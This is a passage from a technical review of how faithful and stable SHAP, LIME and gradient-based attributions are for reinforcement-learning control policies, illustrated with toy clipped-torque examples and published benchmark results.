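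Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to adapt easily to continuous actions. This seems right for explanations of behaviour, since the first network could predict the torques directly and the second could output one attribution for each pair of reading and torque. Beechey and Şimşek see continuous states as the harder problem, because stored experience covers only a small part of the state space. A first test could use a simulated task with two or three readings, where a very large sample of visited states would give reliable conditional averages to compare with the networks' output.

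## Do the features ranked important change the action and the return?

Attributions rank the features for any choice of value function, and a removal test checks that ranking against the policy. The analyst replaces the top-ranked features with neutral values, such as their means, and records how much the output changes. Measuring the change in the action takes one query per altered state, while measuring the change in the return requires running whole episodes with those features replaced. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which removing the lowest-ranked features should make little difference.

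### Deletion and insertion for a torque

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two usual tests for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class, which should fall steeply. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and the probability should rise steeply. Each test's score is the area under its curve.

A torque has no class probability, but a change in it has a size. Let $T_m$ be the $m$ top-ranked readings by absolute attribution, and let $s^{-T}$ be the state with the readings in $T$ set to their means. The scaled difference between the actions in two states is

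$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{A}\frac{|a_k(s) - a_k(s')|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of action dimension $k$, as in the pooled importance score for SHAP. The two curves are then

$$D(m) = d\big(s,\, s^{-T_m}\big), \qquad I(m) = d\big(s,\, s^{-\bar T_m}\big)$$

where $\bar T_m$ contains all the readings outside $T_m$. A good ranking makes the deletion curve $D$ rise quickly and the insertion curve $I$ fall quickly.

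Removing almost any reading changes the action somewhat, so the deletion and insertion curves are hard to interpret on their own. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), which adapts both tests to real-valued forecasts, compares each curve with one for a random feature order. Across 30 sales series, the attributions beat the random order in both tests with all five random seeds ($p < 0.001$ for deletion and $p < 0.01$ for insertion).

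*Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a similar absolute difference and predicts that it will grow as more features are removed. The difference need not grow when the action is a torque. If one feature raises the torque by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, removing the first changes the torque by 0.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A dip in the deletion curve is therefore not evidence against the ranking.

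A gentler test adds noise to the readings instead of replacing them. If $\varepsilon_T$ is Gaussian noise on the readings in $T$ only, and $B_m$ is the $m$ lowest-ranked readings, the prediction gaps on important and unimportant features are

$$\mathrm{PGI}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(s,\, s + \varepsilon_{T_m})\big], \qquad \mathrm{PGU}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(s,\, s + \varepsilon_{B_m})\big]$$

The first should be large and the second small.

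### The toy policy under removal

The mean of the toy agent's two visited states is $(0, 0)$, and its action has a standard deviation of 1, so no scaling is necessary. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the policy $\mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ gives these results:

| Set to the mean | State queried | Action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $\omega$ | (0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
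| both | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Removing $\theta$ first gives a deletion curve of 0, 0.6, 1, with an average height of 0.55. Removing $\omega$ first gives an average height of 0.35, so a random order would average 0.45. SHAP's values of 0.7 and 0.3 put $\theta$ first, which is the better order. LIME's bin coefficients of 1.4 and 0.6 give the same order, and values of 0.51 and 0.49 would too, because the test uses only the ranking. When the action is real-valued, an analyst can do better by comparing each attribution with the signed change in the action that removing the feature causes.

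The policy never visits any of the three queried states in operation. The policy with swapped weights, $\mathrm{clip}(\theta + 2\omega, -1, 1)$, behaves identically in operation, but at the queried states $\omega$ moves its action by 0.6 and $\theta$ by 0.2. Mean replacement is also very close to how KernelSHAP computes its values, so this test favors marginal SHAP. Conditional Shapley values, which give each reading 0.5, would do no better than a random order, although they are correct by their own definition.

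In the noise test, by contrast, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to either reading changes the action by less than 0.001 on average, because the action is saturated.

Mean replacement can also fail when the action is at its limit. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the policy $\mathrm{clip}(3\theta + 3\omega, -1, 1)$ clips a sum of 2.4 to an action of 1. Replacing either reading with its mean of zero leaves the action at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.

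Very confident classifiers may cause similar trouble. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, replaced the top features with their means in models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. For one model, the fidelity score was about 0.62 whether they replaced 3 of the 83 features or 82, which they attribute to the model's overconfidence. But three features might have carried nearly all the effect, and a random ranking would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They also interpret a score of 1 as a large change, although the score equals 1 when replacing features changes nothing. They count a LIME score of 0.984 for a neural network as a success, but it means that replacing LIME's top three features hardly changed the prediction.

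### Seven explainers on game-playing agents

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, ran removal tests on seven explanation methods. All their policies choose among discrete actions, so the results are indirect evidence about policies that output torques. The four environments with tabular states were Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 readings and 52 actions, and three small tasks: Lunar Lander (8 readings, 4 actions), Cart Pole (4 readings, 2 actions) and Flappy Bird (12 readings, 2 actions). They trained an actor-critic policy for the basketball game and DQN policies for the others.

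TabularSHAP, the paper's own method, fits an ensemble of decision trees to recorded states and actions and computes exact SHAP values for the trees, so it explains an approximation of the policy. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients use the network's gradients. Perturbation saliency and SARFA alter the inputs and measure the effect. TabularLIME is LIME for tabular data.

Two of the metrics, AIM and AUM, measure how often the policy chooses the same action after some readings are set to zero. AIM masks the important readings, so lower is better, and AUM masks the unimportant ones, so higher is better. Each score is the area under the curve of that frequency against the number of readings masked. A random ranking would have the same expected AIM and AUM, so the gap between them shows whether a method's ranking is better than random.

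| AIM / AUM | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 / 0.894 | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 0.331 / 0.566 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 |
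| SARFA | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / 0.573 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 |
| TabularLIME | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 |

TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons. In Flappy Bird, the other six methods did worse than chance, since masking the readings they ranked important preserved the action more often than masking the ones they ranked unimportant. The Flappy Bird agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped, which makes agreement between actions an insensitive measure.

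The other two metrics are PGI, where higher is better, and PGU, where lower is better.

| PGI / PGU | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / 1.685 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 |
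| Integrated gradients | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 | 3.104 / 1.738 |
| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 |
| TabularLIME | 0.954 / 0.274 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 |

With noise instead of masking, TabularLIME does best in four of the eight comparisons and the gradient-based methods in three. The reversal is clearest in Cart Pole, where, on the same policy, TabularSHAP passes the masking test by a wide margin but does worse than chance with noise, while TabularLIME does the opposite.

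Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the uncertainty of noise-based testing. This seems unconvincing, because masking with zeros also perturbs the input, usually by more. More likely, the metrics measure different things. Gaps as large as 6 can't be differences in probability, so for the DQN agents they are probably changes in the network's return estimates. If so, masking tests whether the chosen action changes, while noise tests how much the estimated return changes, which can be a lot even when the action stays the same.

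The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues ranked the readings by both signed and absolute attribution and kept whichever gave the better result. For a torque, an analyst should choose the absolute ranking in advance, because the sign gives the direction of the push.

### Blinding an agent to one reading

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether SHAP importance predicts return, using the same six continuous-control agents as in their background-data experiment. They computed KernelSHAP values for 1,000 states with 1,000 background states and pooled them into one importance score per reading. Then they fixed one reading at a time at its average, to hide its actual value from the agent, and ran 100 episodes. If SHAP importance predicts return, hiding a more important reading should result in a lower return, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

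The last column of the table gives a rough 95% interval, calculated from the correlation and the number of readings.

| Task | Readings | Correlation | $R^2$ | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 0.826 | −0.98 to −0.57 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.829 | 0.687 | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 0.472 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 0.310 | −0.77 to −0.22 |
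| Half Cheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 0.281 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.001 | −0.62 to 0.58 |

In five of the six tasks, a feature's importance for the action helps predict its importance for the return, but not well enough to choose which sensor to leave out. In Half Cheetah, importance accounts for 28% of the variation in return, and Engelhardt and colleagues note many cases in the larger tasks where the less important of two readings caused the bigger loss. They see a stronger link in the simpler tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the order of the five tasks could be partly due to chance, and each task had only one trained agent.

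In Hopper, the agent's return fell from about 3,660 to nearly the same low level whichever reading was hidden. When the returns barely differ, no ranking can correlate with them reliably, so the low correlation is weak evidence of how well SHAP orders Hopper's readings. The drops in return do show that the agent may need a reading even if its SHAP score is low.

An average return can also mislead. Most blinded Swimmer agents performed consistently, but the one that couldn't observe the angle of its front tip had either very good or very bad episodes, and the average describes neither. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that the rear rotor has to swing to the side opposite the tip. The agent still observes the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent has to guess which way to swing the rotor. A right guess earns a good return, but after a wrong one the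 robot stops moving.

### Why a small attribution can prevent a fall

Engelhardt and colleagues watched the episodes in which losing a reading with low importance substantially reduced the return. Each time, the robot fell over or the episode ended early because a reading had left its permitted range. A Hopper episode that ends at step 200 of 1,000 loses roughly four-fifths of its return, however well the agent moved until then.

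They suggest that SHAP's trouble with interactions between features might explain the mismatch. Interactions may contribute, but a system with a single reading can produce it too. Suppose a robot's lean $x$ grows by 10% per step unless a motor corrects it, and the policy applies a torque of $-0.5x$:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + a_t + \text{noise}, \qquad a_t = -0.5\,x_t$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the lean stays close to zero, and its average absolute attribution is about 0.005. A reading that changed the torque by 0.5 in every stroke would rank as 100 times as important. But if the agent can't read the lean, the torque stays at its average of zero, and a lean of 0.01 grows past 1 in 49 steps. The lean's attribution is small because the controller keeps the lean near its mean, and for a linear policy the attribution equals the coefficient times the reading's distance from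 its mean.

Averaging over states can similarly understate the importance of a sensor reading that matters only in emergencies. If the reading changes the torque by 1 unit in 10 of 1,000 steps and has no effect in the rest, its average importance is 0.01, even if those 10 steps keep the robot upright. An engineer trying to identify safety-critical sensors should therefore check the largest attributions and the states just before a failure, as well as the averages.

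Removing readings one at a time also misses dependence on several readings jointly. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several readings together often ruined performance even when hiding each one alone had made little difference. The $3\theta + 3\omega$ policy needs one of its two readings, but either can replace the other. Shapley values give each reading 0.5 because the average includes cases in which the other is already missing. The pooled scores may therefore be right to rank some readings as important even though hiding each one alone has little effect.

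### Robots that act on camera images

Most newer removal tests with continuous actions involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These tests hide whole images or image regions instead of single readings, so they are more relevant to the link between action and outcome than to KernelSHAP or LIME.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on 30 simulated manipulation tasks. The model takes four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. They cut a successful run of each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate block. To compute a block's Shapley value, they replaced blocks with average or empty inputs, reran the task and recorded whether it succeeded.

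They then compared several rankings by deleting or keeping the top one to five blocks. The table shows the success lost in deletion and recovered in insertion, so higher is better for both.

| Basis of the ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Success lost when one block goes | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
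| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by the immediate change in action does much better than chance, which is consistent with the correlations for five of the six agents in Engelhardt and colleagues' study. Ranking by success does better still, as expected, since the ranking and the test use the same outcome and replacements. Removing one block at a time takes much less computation and did about as well on deletion. Insertion scores are low because the robot can do little with only a few blocks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a related reason to prefer deletion, which is that it starts near a real input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one.

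The effect of removing a block also depended on which other blocks were missing. Among pairs of blocks that seemed to overlap, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 0.082 when it was not. In many of these cases the robot still completed the task without returning to its original path, so a large change in actions doesn't have to reduce the return.

The most important input also changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 tasks. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) similarly found that corrupting the image did less harm during grasping than during reaching and transport. Hiding an input for a whole episode can't show in which phases the agent needs it.

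### Retraining as a control

The main objection to all these tests is that removing a feature creates states the agent never visited in training. If a Hopper agent falls when the thigh angle in its input is fixed at the average, the cause may be the loss of information about the angle or a combination of readings that never occurred in training.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) showed how large this problem can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike the classifier's training data, not from lost information.

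Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) trains a new model after each removal of features. In a test on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, even the worst possible ranking seemed good without retraining, because removing uninformative features also lowered the original model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed. On real images, ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and a related method did no better than random rankings.

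Engelhardt and colleagues used the same control on Hopper. They trained new agents, each with one reading set to zero throughout, and for most readings the return recovered to about 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the thigh angle, the torso angle and the foot's angular velocity. No retrained agent matched the original's return of 3,660. The correlation between the original agent's SHAP importance and the new returns was 0.205, which is slightly in the wrong direction, since removing a more important reading should leave a lower return.

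The recovery shows that Hopper's other readings contain enough information for a different agent to hop, not that the original agent could do without the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining tests a different model, but argue that if accuracy still drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original. The argument is weaker when accuracy holds up, because another input may carry the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites work that treats accuracy after retraining as a measure of the information left in the data, which is a fact about the task rather than the original agent.

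Retraining is therefore better suited to choosing sensors for a new robot. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, ranked nine types of feedback for a simulated four-legged robot, using integrated gradients instead of SHAP or LIME. Joint positions and the body's orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity made up about 80% of the total importance. They then trained new policies with two to four of these top-ranked types, depending on the skill, or with only the five lower-ranked types. They measured performance relative to policies trained with all nine.

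| Skill | Top-ranked types: average performance | Low-ranked types: forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | 94.7% | not applicable |
| Trotting | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | 93.7% | 5.9% |

For balance recovery, the best policy with low-ranked types performed about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

This is good evidence that the selected sensors are enough, but weaker evidence for the ranking. The policies with top-ranked types also started training from specially chosen poses, which may have helped them, and the study didn't compare them with policies using random sets of sensors. The low-ranked types included foot positions, from which a network could largely work out the joint positions. The policies with low-ranked types therefore probably did poorly because they lacked orientation and velocity, and their results don't show whether joint positions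 deserved their high rank.

Another option is to include missing inputs in the original training, which takes less compute than retraining for every ranking. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) describes this approach. For example, a robot trained with random sensor dropouts would already have encountered the altered inputs. But someone has to plan for this before training, and the resulting policy will probably rely on its sensors differently.

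### Realistic replacements

The analyst can also keep the same policy and fill in the missing readings from visited states that match the known ones, as the conditional rule does. In the toy example, this replaces a removed reading with its actual value, so removing either one alone never changes the action, even though the policy's formula uses both. This test measures only whether a reading adds information to the others.

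No replacement value for a feature is neutral, so the choice should depend on the purpose, as it does between marginal and conditional values. An engineer studying sensor failure can feed the policy a frozen, drifting or zero reading. Unvisited states don't invalidate this test, because a real fault would produce them too.

When there is no clearly right value to replace a removed feature with, it helps to compare the removal with a control. *See like a Robot* (2026) masked the robot and the target object in the input of a manipulation policy, then masked equally large areas elsewhere. Success rates were 51.5% and 52.5% with the control masks, and lower with the robot and object masked. Only the extra loss is evidence that the policy needs those regions specifically. An equivalent control for a Swimmer policy is to change the same number of randomly chosen readings by similar amounts, relative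 to each reading's usual spread.

Using several replacements is another safeguard. Kim and Park repeated their attributions with grey, blurred and noisy images as well as average ones. The rank correlations between the versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so the most important blocks were largely the same, but their exact order differed.

### Editing the state and rerunning the policy

A removal curve scores a whole ranking, but an engineer often wants to check one statement, such as "the robot braked because the obstacle was close". The engineer can test this directly by moving the obstacle farther away in the policy's input and checking whether the robot still brakes.

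*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun et al., 2026) automates such checks for explanations that a language model writes using SHAP and other tools. Its system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims. It tests each doubtful claim up to three times, either by editing the state and running the policy on it or by searching for an edit that changes the action. It then drops or rewrites claims that don't match how the policy behaves.

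FAX was tested on three policies for Crafter, a survival game with discrete actions, in 41 scenarios. The language model that wrote the explanations also evaluated them. It read each explanation, proposed five edits to the state and predicted the policy's action after each edit. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right, against 20% for the strongest baseline and 17% for FAX without verification. When the model reflected on its draft explanation without testing it against the policy, 18% were right. The gain therefore came from querying the policy, though more than half the predictions were still wrong.

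Kim and colleagues admit that simpler claims can lead to easier tests. The system also checks its claims with the same kind of edit that the benchmark uses for scoring, which gives it an advantage. Kim and colleagues didn't include a control that used the same number of extra queries without testing particular claims.

For continuous actions, the predicted change can be a number. An analyst might claim that the angle adds 0.6 to the toy policy's torque compared with an average angle. Setting $\theta$ to 0 confirms this exactly. It doesn't confirm the SHAP value of 0.7, because that value averages the angle's effect over the two orders in which the readings can be added. Testing a claim about a Shapley value therefore takes more than one edit.

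Tests that edit features can also reject true claims. FAX counts a claim that a feature is critical as refuted if removing that feature leaves the action unchanged. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, this rule would reject the claims for both $\theta$ and $\omega$ in the $3\theta + 3\omega$ policy, because removing either one alone leaves the action unchanged. Editing readings in pairs as well as one at a time would detect this case.

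Bezold and colleagues used a simpler version of the check on their compressor controller. They built states by hand, for example with rising pressure and rising forecast demand, and looked at whether the controller responded smoothly and where it switched compressors on. Many of these states were extreme and absent from the training data. The responses show how the network behaves in those states, but they describe normal operation only if the plant can reach them. They also show only the controller's action. To find out whether a reading matters for pressure or energy use over a day, an engineer would have to run the simulated plant with that reading altered for as long as a real fault might last.

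## How much explanations change between runs, nearby states and time steps

A removal test checks one set of attributions, but an engineer who explains the same torque again may get a different set. Attributions can change because the explainer draws new random samples, the state shifts slightly, the robot moves over time, or someone retrains the policy with another random seed. Any difference caused by new random samples is error, because the policy and the state are unchanged. A retrained policy is a different function, so its correct attributions may well differ too. Changes between nearby states or time steps are harder to judge, because the policy may really respond differently in the new state.

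### Explaining the same state twice

LIME draws new artificial states each time it runs, so its coefficients vary. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, measure this by explaining each input $K = 10$ times with different seeds. If $\beta^{(k)}$ is the list of coefficients from run $k$ and $\bar\beta$ is their average over the runs, the score is

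$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|\beta^{(k)} - \bar\beta\|}{\|\bar\beta\|}$$

A score of 1 means that every run gave the same coefficients. Nanduri and colleagues describe LIME as very consistent for a network that detects power-line faults and less consistent for one that predicts buildings' energy use, but don't give the scores.

How much the coefficients vary between runs depends on how nonlinear the policy is near the state. Where the toy policy $a = \mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ is exactly linear, every run gives slopes of 2 and 1. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, samples with a standard deviation of 0.2 cover both the saturated and the unsaturated region. The slope for $\theta$ then averages 0.65, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.015 for 5,000 equally weighted samples and about 0.1 for 100. Drawing more samples reduces this error, whereas fixing the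 seed only makes every run return the same inaccurate estimate.

The stability score is unreliable when a motor is at its limit. With a very narrow kernel, all the coefficients are zero, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the coefficients are only close to zero, tiny differences between runs can make the score strongly negative. Reporting the standard deviation of each coefficient, in its own units, avoids this problem.

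KernelSHAP can evaluate every subset of Swimmer's readings, so its only randomness comes from the choice of background states. Engelhardt and colleagues repeated each run five times, found little variance, and called KernelSHAP remarkably robust. However, their error bars show how much the average error varied between runs, not how much the attributions varied. With five randomly sampled background states, each Swimmer run had an error of about 0.14 standard deviations of the action. If the errors in two runs are independent, their attributions differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, even though both runs have the same average error.

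### A small shift of the state

The simplest measure for nearby states is the local Lipschitz ratio, which is the largest change in the attributions $\phi$ per unit of change in the state, over a small neighbourhood $N(s)$:

$$L(s) = \max_{s' \in N(s)} \frac{\|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\|}{\|s - s'\|}$$

Xiong and colleagues use a version based on relative changes, called relative input stability (RIS):

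$$\mathrm{RIS}(s) = \max_{s' \in N(s)} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(s) - \phi(s')}{\phi(s)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{s - s'}{s}\right\|,\ \varepsilon\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are done separately for each reading, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. Relative changes remove the units but give too much weight to readings that hardly matter. For example, an attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change.

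Rank correlation between neighbouring states measures only how well the readings keep their order, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With Swimmer's eight readings, swapping two adjacent readings in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.976, whether they are the top two or the bottom two. An analyst who cares mainly about the top-ranked readings therefore needs to check them separately.

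Explanations of the toy policy can behave very differently over the same small shift. Suppose $\omega$ stays at 0.4 while $\theta$ moves from 0.29 to 0.31. The sum $2\theta + \omega$ goes from 0.98 to 1.02, so the action rises from 0.98 to its limit of 1. KernelSHAP uses the two visited states as background data.

| Explanation | At $\theta = 0.29$ | At $\theta = 0.31$ | Change per unit of $\theta$ |
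|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 112 |
| LIME, sample spread 0.02 | 1.35, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.33 | 39 |
| LIME, sample spread 0.2 | 1.04, 0.52 | 0.96, 0.48 | 4.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.63, 0.35 | 0.655, 0.345 | 1.3 |
| LIME with two bins | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.4, 0.6 | 0 |

The narrow LIME fit is faithful to the policy's slope at both states. At 0.29, raising $\theta$ by 0.005 raises the action by 0.01, and at 0.31 the same increase leaves the action unchanged. But the explanation is unstable because the slope jumps at $\theta = 0.3$. The ratio grows without limit as the two states approach that point from opposite sides. RIS is about 21 when calculated from 0.29, but from 0.31 it requires dividing by an attribution of zero. Rank correlation is undefined because the readings tie at 0.31.

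KernelSHAP is steadier because it averages actions, and a clipped action is still continuous even though its slope jumps. For the same reason, the KernelSHAP values barely show that the motor has reached its limit. LIME with bins is perfectly steady because it uses only the sign of each reading. If $\theta$ crossed zero, its coefficient would change sign because it would then measure the effect of leaving the other bin.

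Whether the jump counts as a fault depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know how a small sensor error would affect the torque needs the narrow fit. For an operator watching attributions on a display, explaining the sum before clipping, which gives 2 and 1 at both states, and showing separately when the motor is at its limit would be better.

Nanduri and colleagues measured how SHAP values change under small input shifts in their two supervised tasks. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the average size of the change to the average size of the attributions. The fault-detection network scored 0.998 and the energy network 0.719. The energy network is the closer comparison for a policy because its output is a real number. A random forest trained on the same energy data scored 0.982, so the task alone doesn't explain the network's low score.

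Nanduri and colleagues blame the network's sensitivity to influential inputs such as building type, but building type can't change by small amounts, because "residential" and "commercial" are separate inputs that are either on or off. Their attributions had average sizes of 2.40 and 2.38. Judging by the reported errors, the predicted quantity has a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so these two attributions must largely cancel. They probably depend on impossible inputs, such as a building that is both residential and commercial, which KernelSHAP creates when it fills in missing features independently. The same could happen with a robot's sensor readings if they always change together.

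### Stability scores for seven explainers

Xiong and colleagues calculated RIS for the game-playing agents from their removal tests and for agents that play Breakout and Pong from screen images. All these agents choose among discrete actions. TabularSHAP and TabularLIME don't apply to images.

| RIS (lower is steadier) | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
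| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.10 | 7.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.71 | 10.34 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.52 | 10.73 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| TabularSHAP | 1.02 | 2.65 | 30.73 | 11.40 | – | – |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.19 | 10.42 | 0.65 | 2.29 |
| Perturbation saliency | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.69 | 11.94 | 0.65 | 3.57 |
| TabularLIME | 1.90 | 2.87 | 34.06 | 14.69 | – | – |

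They conclude that DeepSHAP is the steadiest, followed by integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, and that perturbation-based methods do poorly. This is roughly right on average. Over the four tabular tasks, DeepSHAP has an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.0 for integrated gradients and TabularSHAP, 4.0 for GradientSHAP, 4.5 for SARFA, and 5.75 for perturbation saliency and TabularLIME. But the order varies by task. DeepSHAP has the lowest score in only three of the six tasks, and in the basketball game SARFA is steadier than all three gradient-based methods.

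TabularLIME did best in four of the eight noise-based comparisons of faithfulness, so a poor stability score doesn't imply an unfaithful explanation. Some of its instability may also come from random sampling rather than the shift of the state. If LIME draws new samples for the shifted state, the score includes the random variation between runs, and dividing by a tiny shift magnifies that variation. Using the same random draws at both states would separate the two effects.

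### A reliability index from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose one scale for several kinds of change. They calculate the average distance $\Delta$ between an explanation before and after a change, which they call drift, and convert it to an index of $1/(1+\Delta)$. An index of 1 means no drift. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features, shifts in the data, retraining and time. For a sequence of $T$ states, the temporal index uses the average drift from each state to the next:

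$$\Delta_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} d\big(\phi(s_{t-1}),\, \phi(s_t)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between two explanations.

They did not test the index on reinforcement learning. Their sequential data were EEG recordings of brain activity, motion-sensor recordings of human activities, and hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones. They used small feedforward networks for the first two datasets and an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, to forecast the demand. DeepSHAP used 100 background samples. The table gives the drift between consecutive time steps.

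| Temporal drift (lower is steadier) | EEG | Human activity | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.0121 | 0.0114 | 0.8752 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0236 | 0.0034 | 0.9486 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0263 | 0.0140 | 0.9481 |
| Permutation importance | 0.4746 | 0.4183 | 0.9369 |
| Random attributions | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0061 |

DeepSHAP's temporal index is therefore about 0.99 on the first two datasets and 0.53 on electricity demand. Sengupta and colleagues write that SHAP is noisier over time than integrated gradients on the EEG data, but SHAP's drift on that data is only about half that of integrated gradients.

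Some of the published drift figures are probably not the distances that the formula describes. Random attributions have the lowest drift of the five on every dataset, although they are redrawn at each step and should change a great deal. For retraining, DeepSHAP has a drift of −0.2885 on the activity data, and a distance can't be negative. The figures are therefore weak evidence for choosing between DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

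The study shows that a steady explanation can be useless. In a separate test, an explainer that always returned the same attributions had a perfect temporal index, but its top-ranked features had no predictive value ($R^2$ of about zero). Multiplying each gradient by its input gave an index of only 0.21, but the top-ranked features had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

Sengupta and colleagues also prove a limit on how much explanations drift under small input noise, provided that the model and the explainer change smoothly. In the proof, they treat the explanation as a function of the model's output alone, but KernelSHAP explanations can differ even when the output is the same. The toy policy's action is 1 at both $(0.31, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$, but the attributions are 0.655 and 0.345 at one state and 0.7 and 0.3 at the other.

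### Why attributions swing during a stroke

Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of their Swimmer agent over about 70 time steps, or roughly two strokes. The SHAP value of the tip's sideways velocity for the first rotor's torque fell steeply around step 10 and rose steeply around step 25. They warn against reading these changes as sudden shifts in the velocity's importance, because the torque itself swings from one direction to the other and the velocity makes a large contribution in the torque's direction throughout.

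SHAP attributions have to change when the action changes because they add up to the action minus its mean, a property called efficiency. If a torque drops from 0.9 to −0.9, the attributions must drop by 1.8 in total, so at least one of them has to change a lot. This happens even if the policy uses its readings in the same way throughout. For the policy $a = 0.5x$, where $x$ has a mean of zero, the attribution of $x$ goes from 0.5 to −0.5 as $x$ goes from 1 to −1, although the coefficient stays at 0.5.

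A steep change can still coincide with a real change in how the policy uses a reading, such as the sign reversal in ORCAID's Swimmer surrogate. Plotting each attribution against the value of its reading helps to show whether this has happened. If the points lie on one straight line, the policy gives the reading the same weight throughout. A bend or a second branch suggests that the weight depends on the state. Changes in the attributions while the torque stays constant are also informative, because a change in the action can't explain them.

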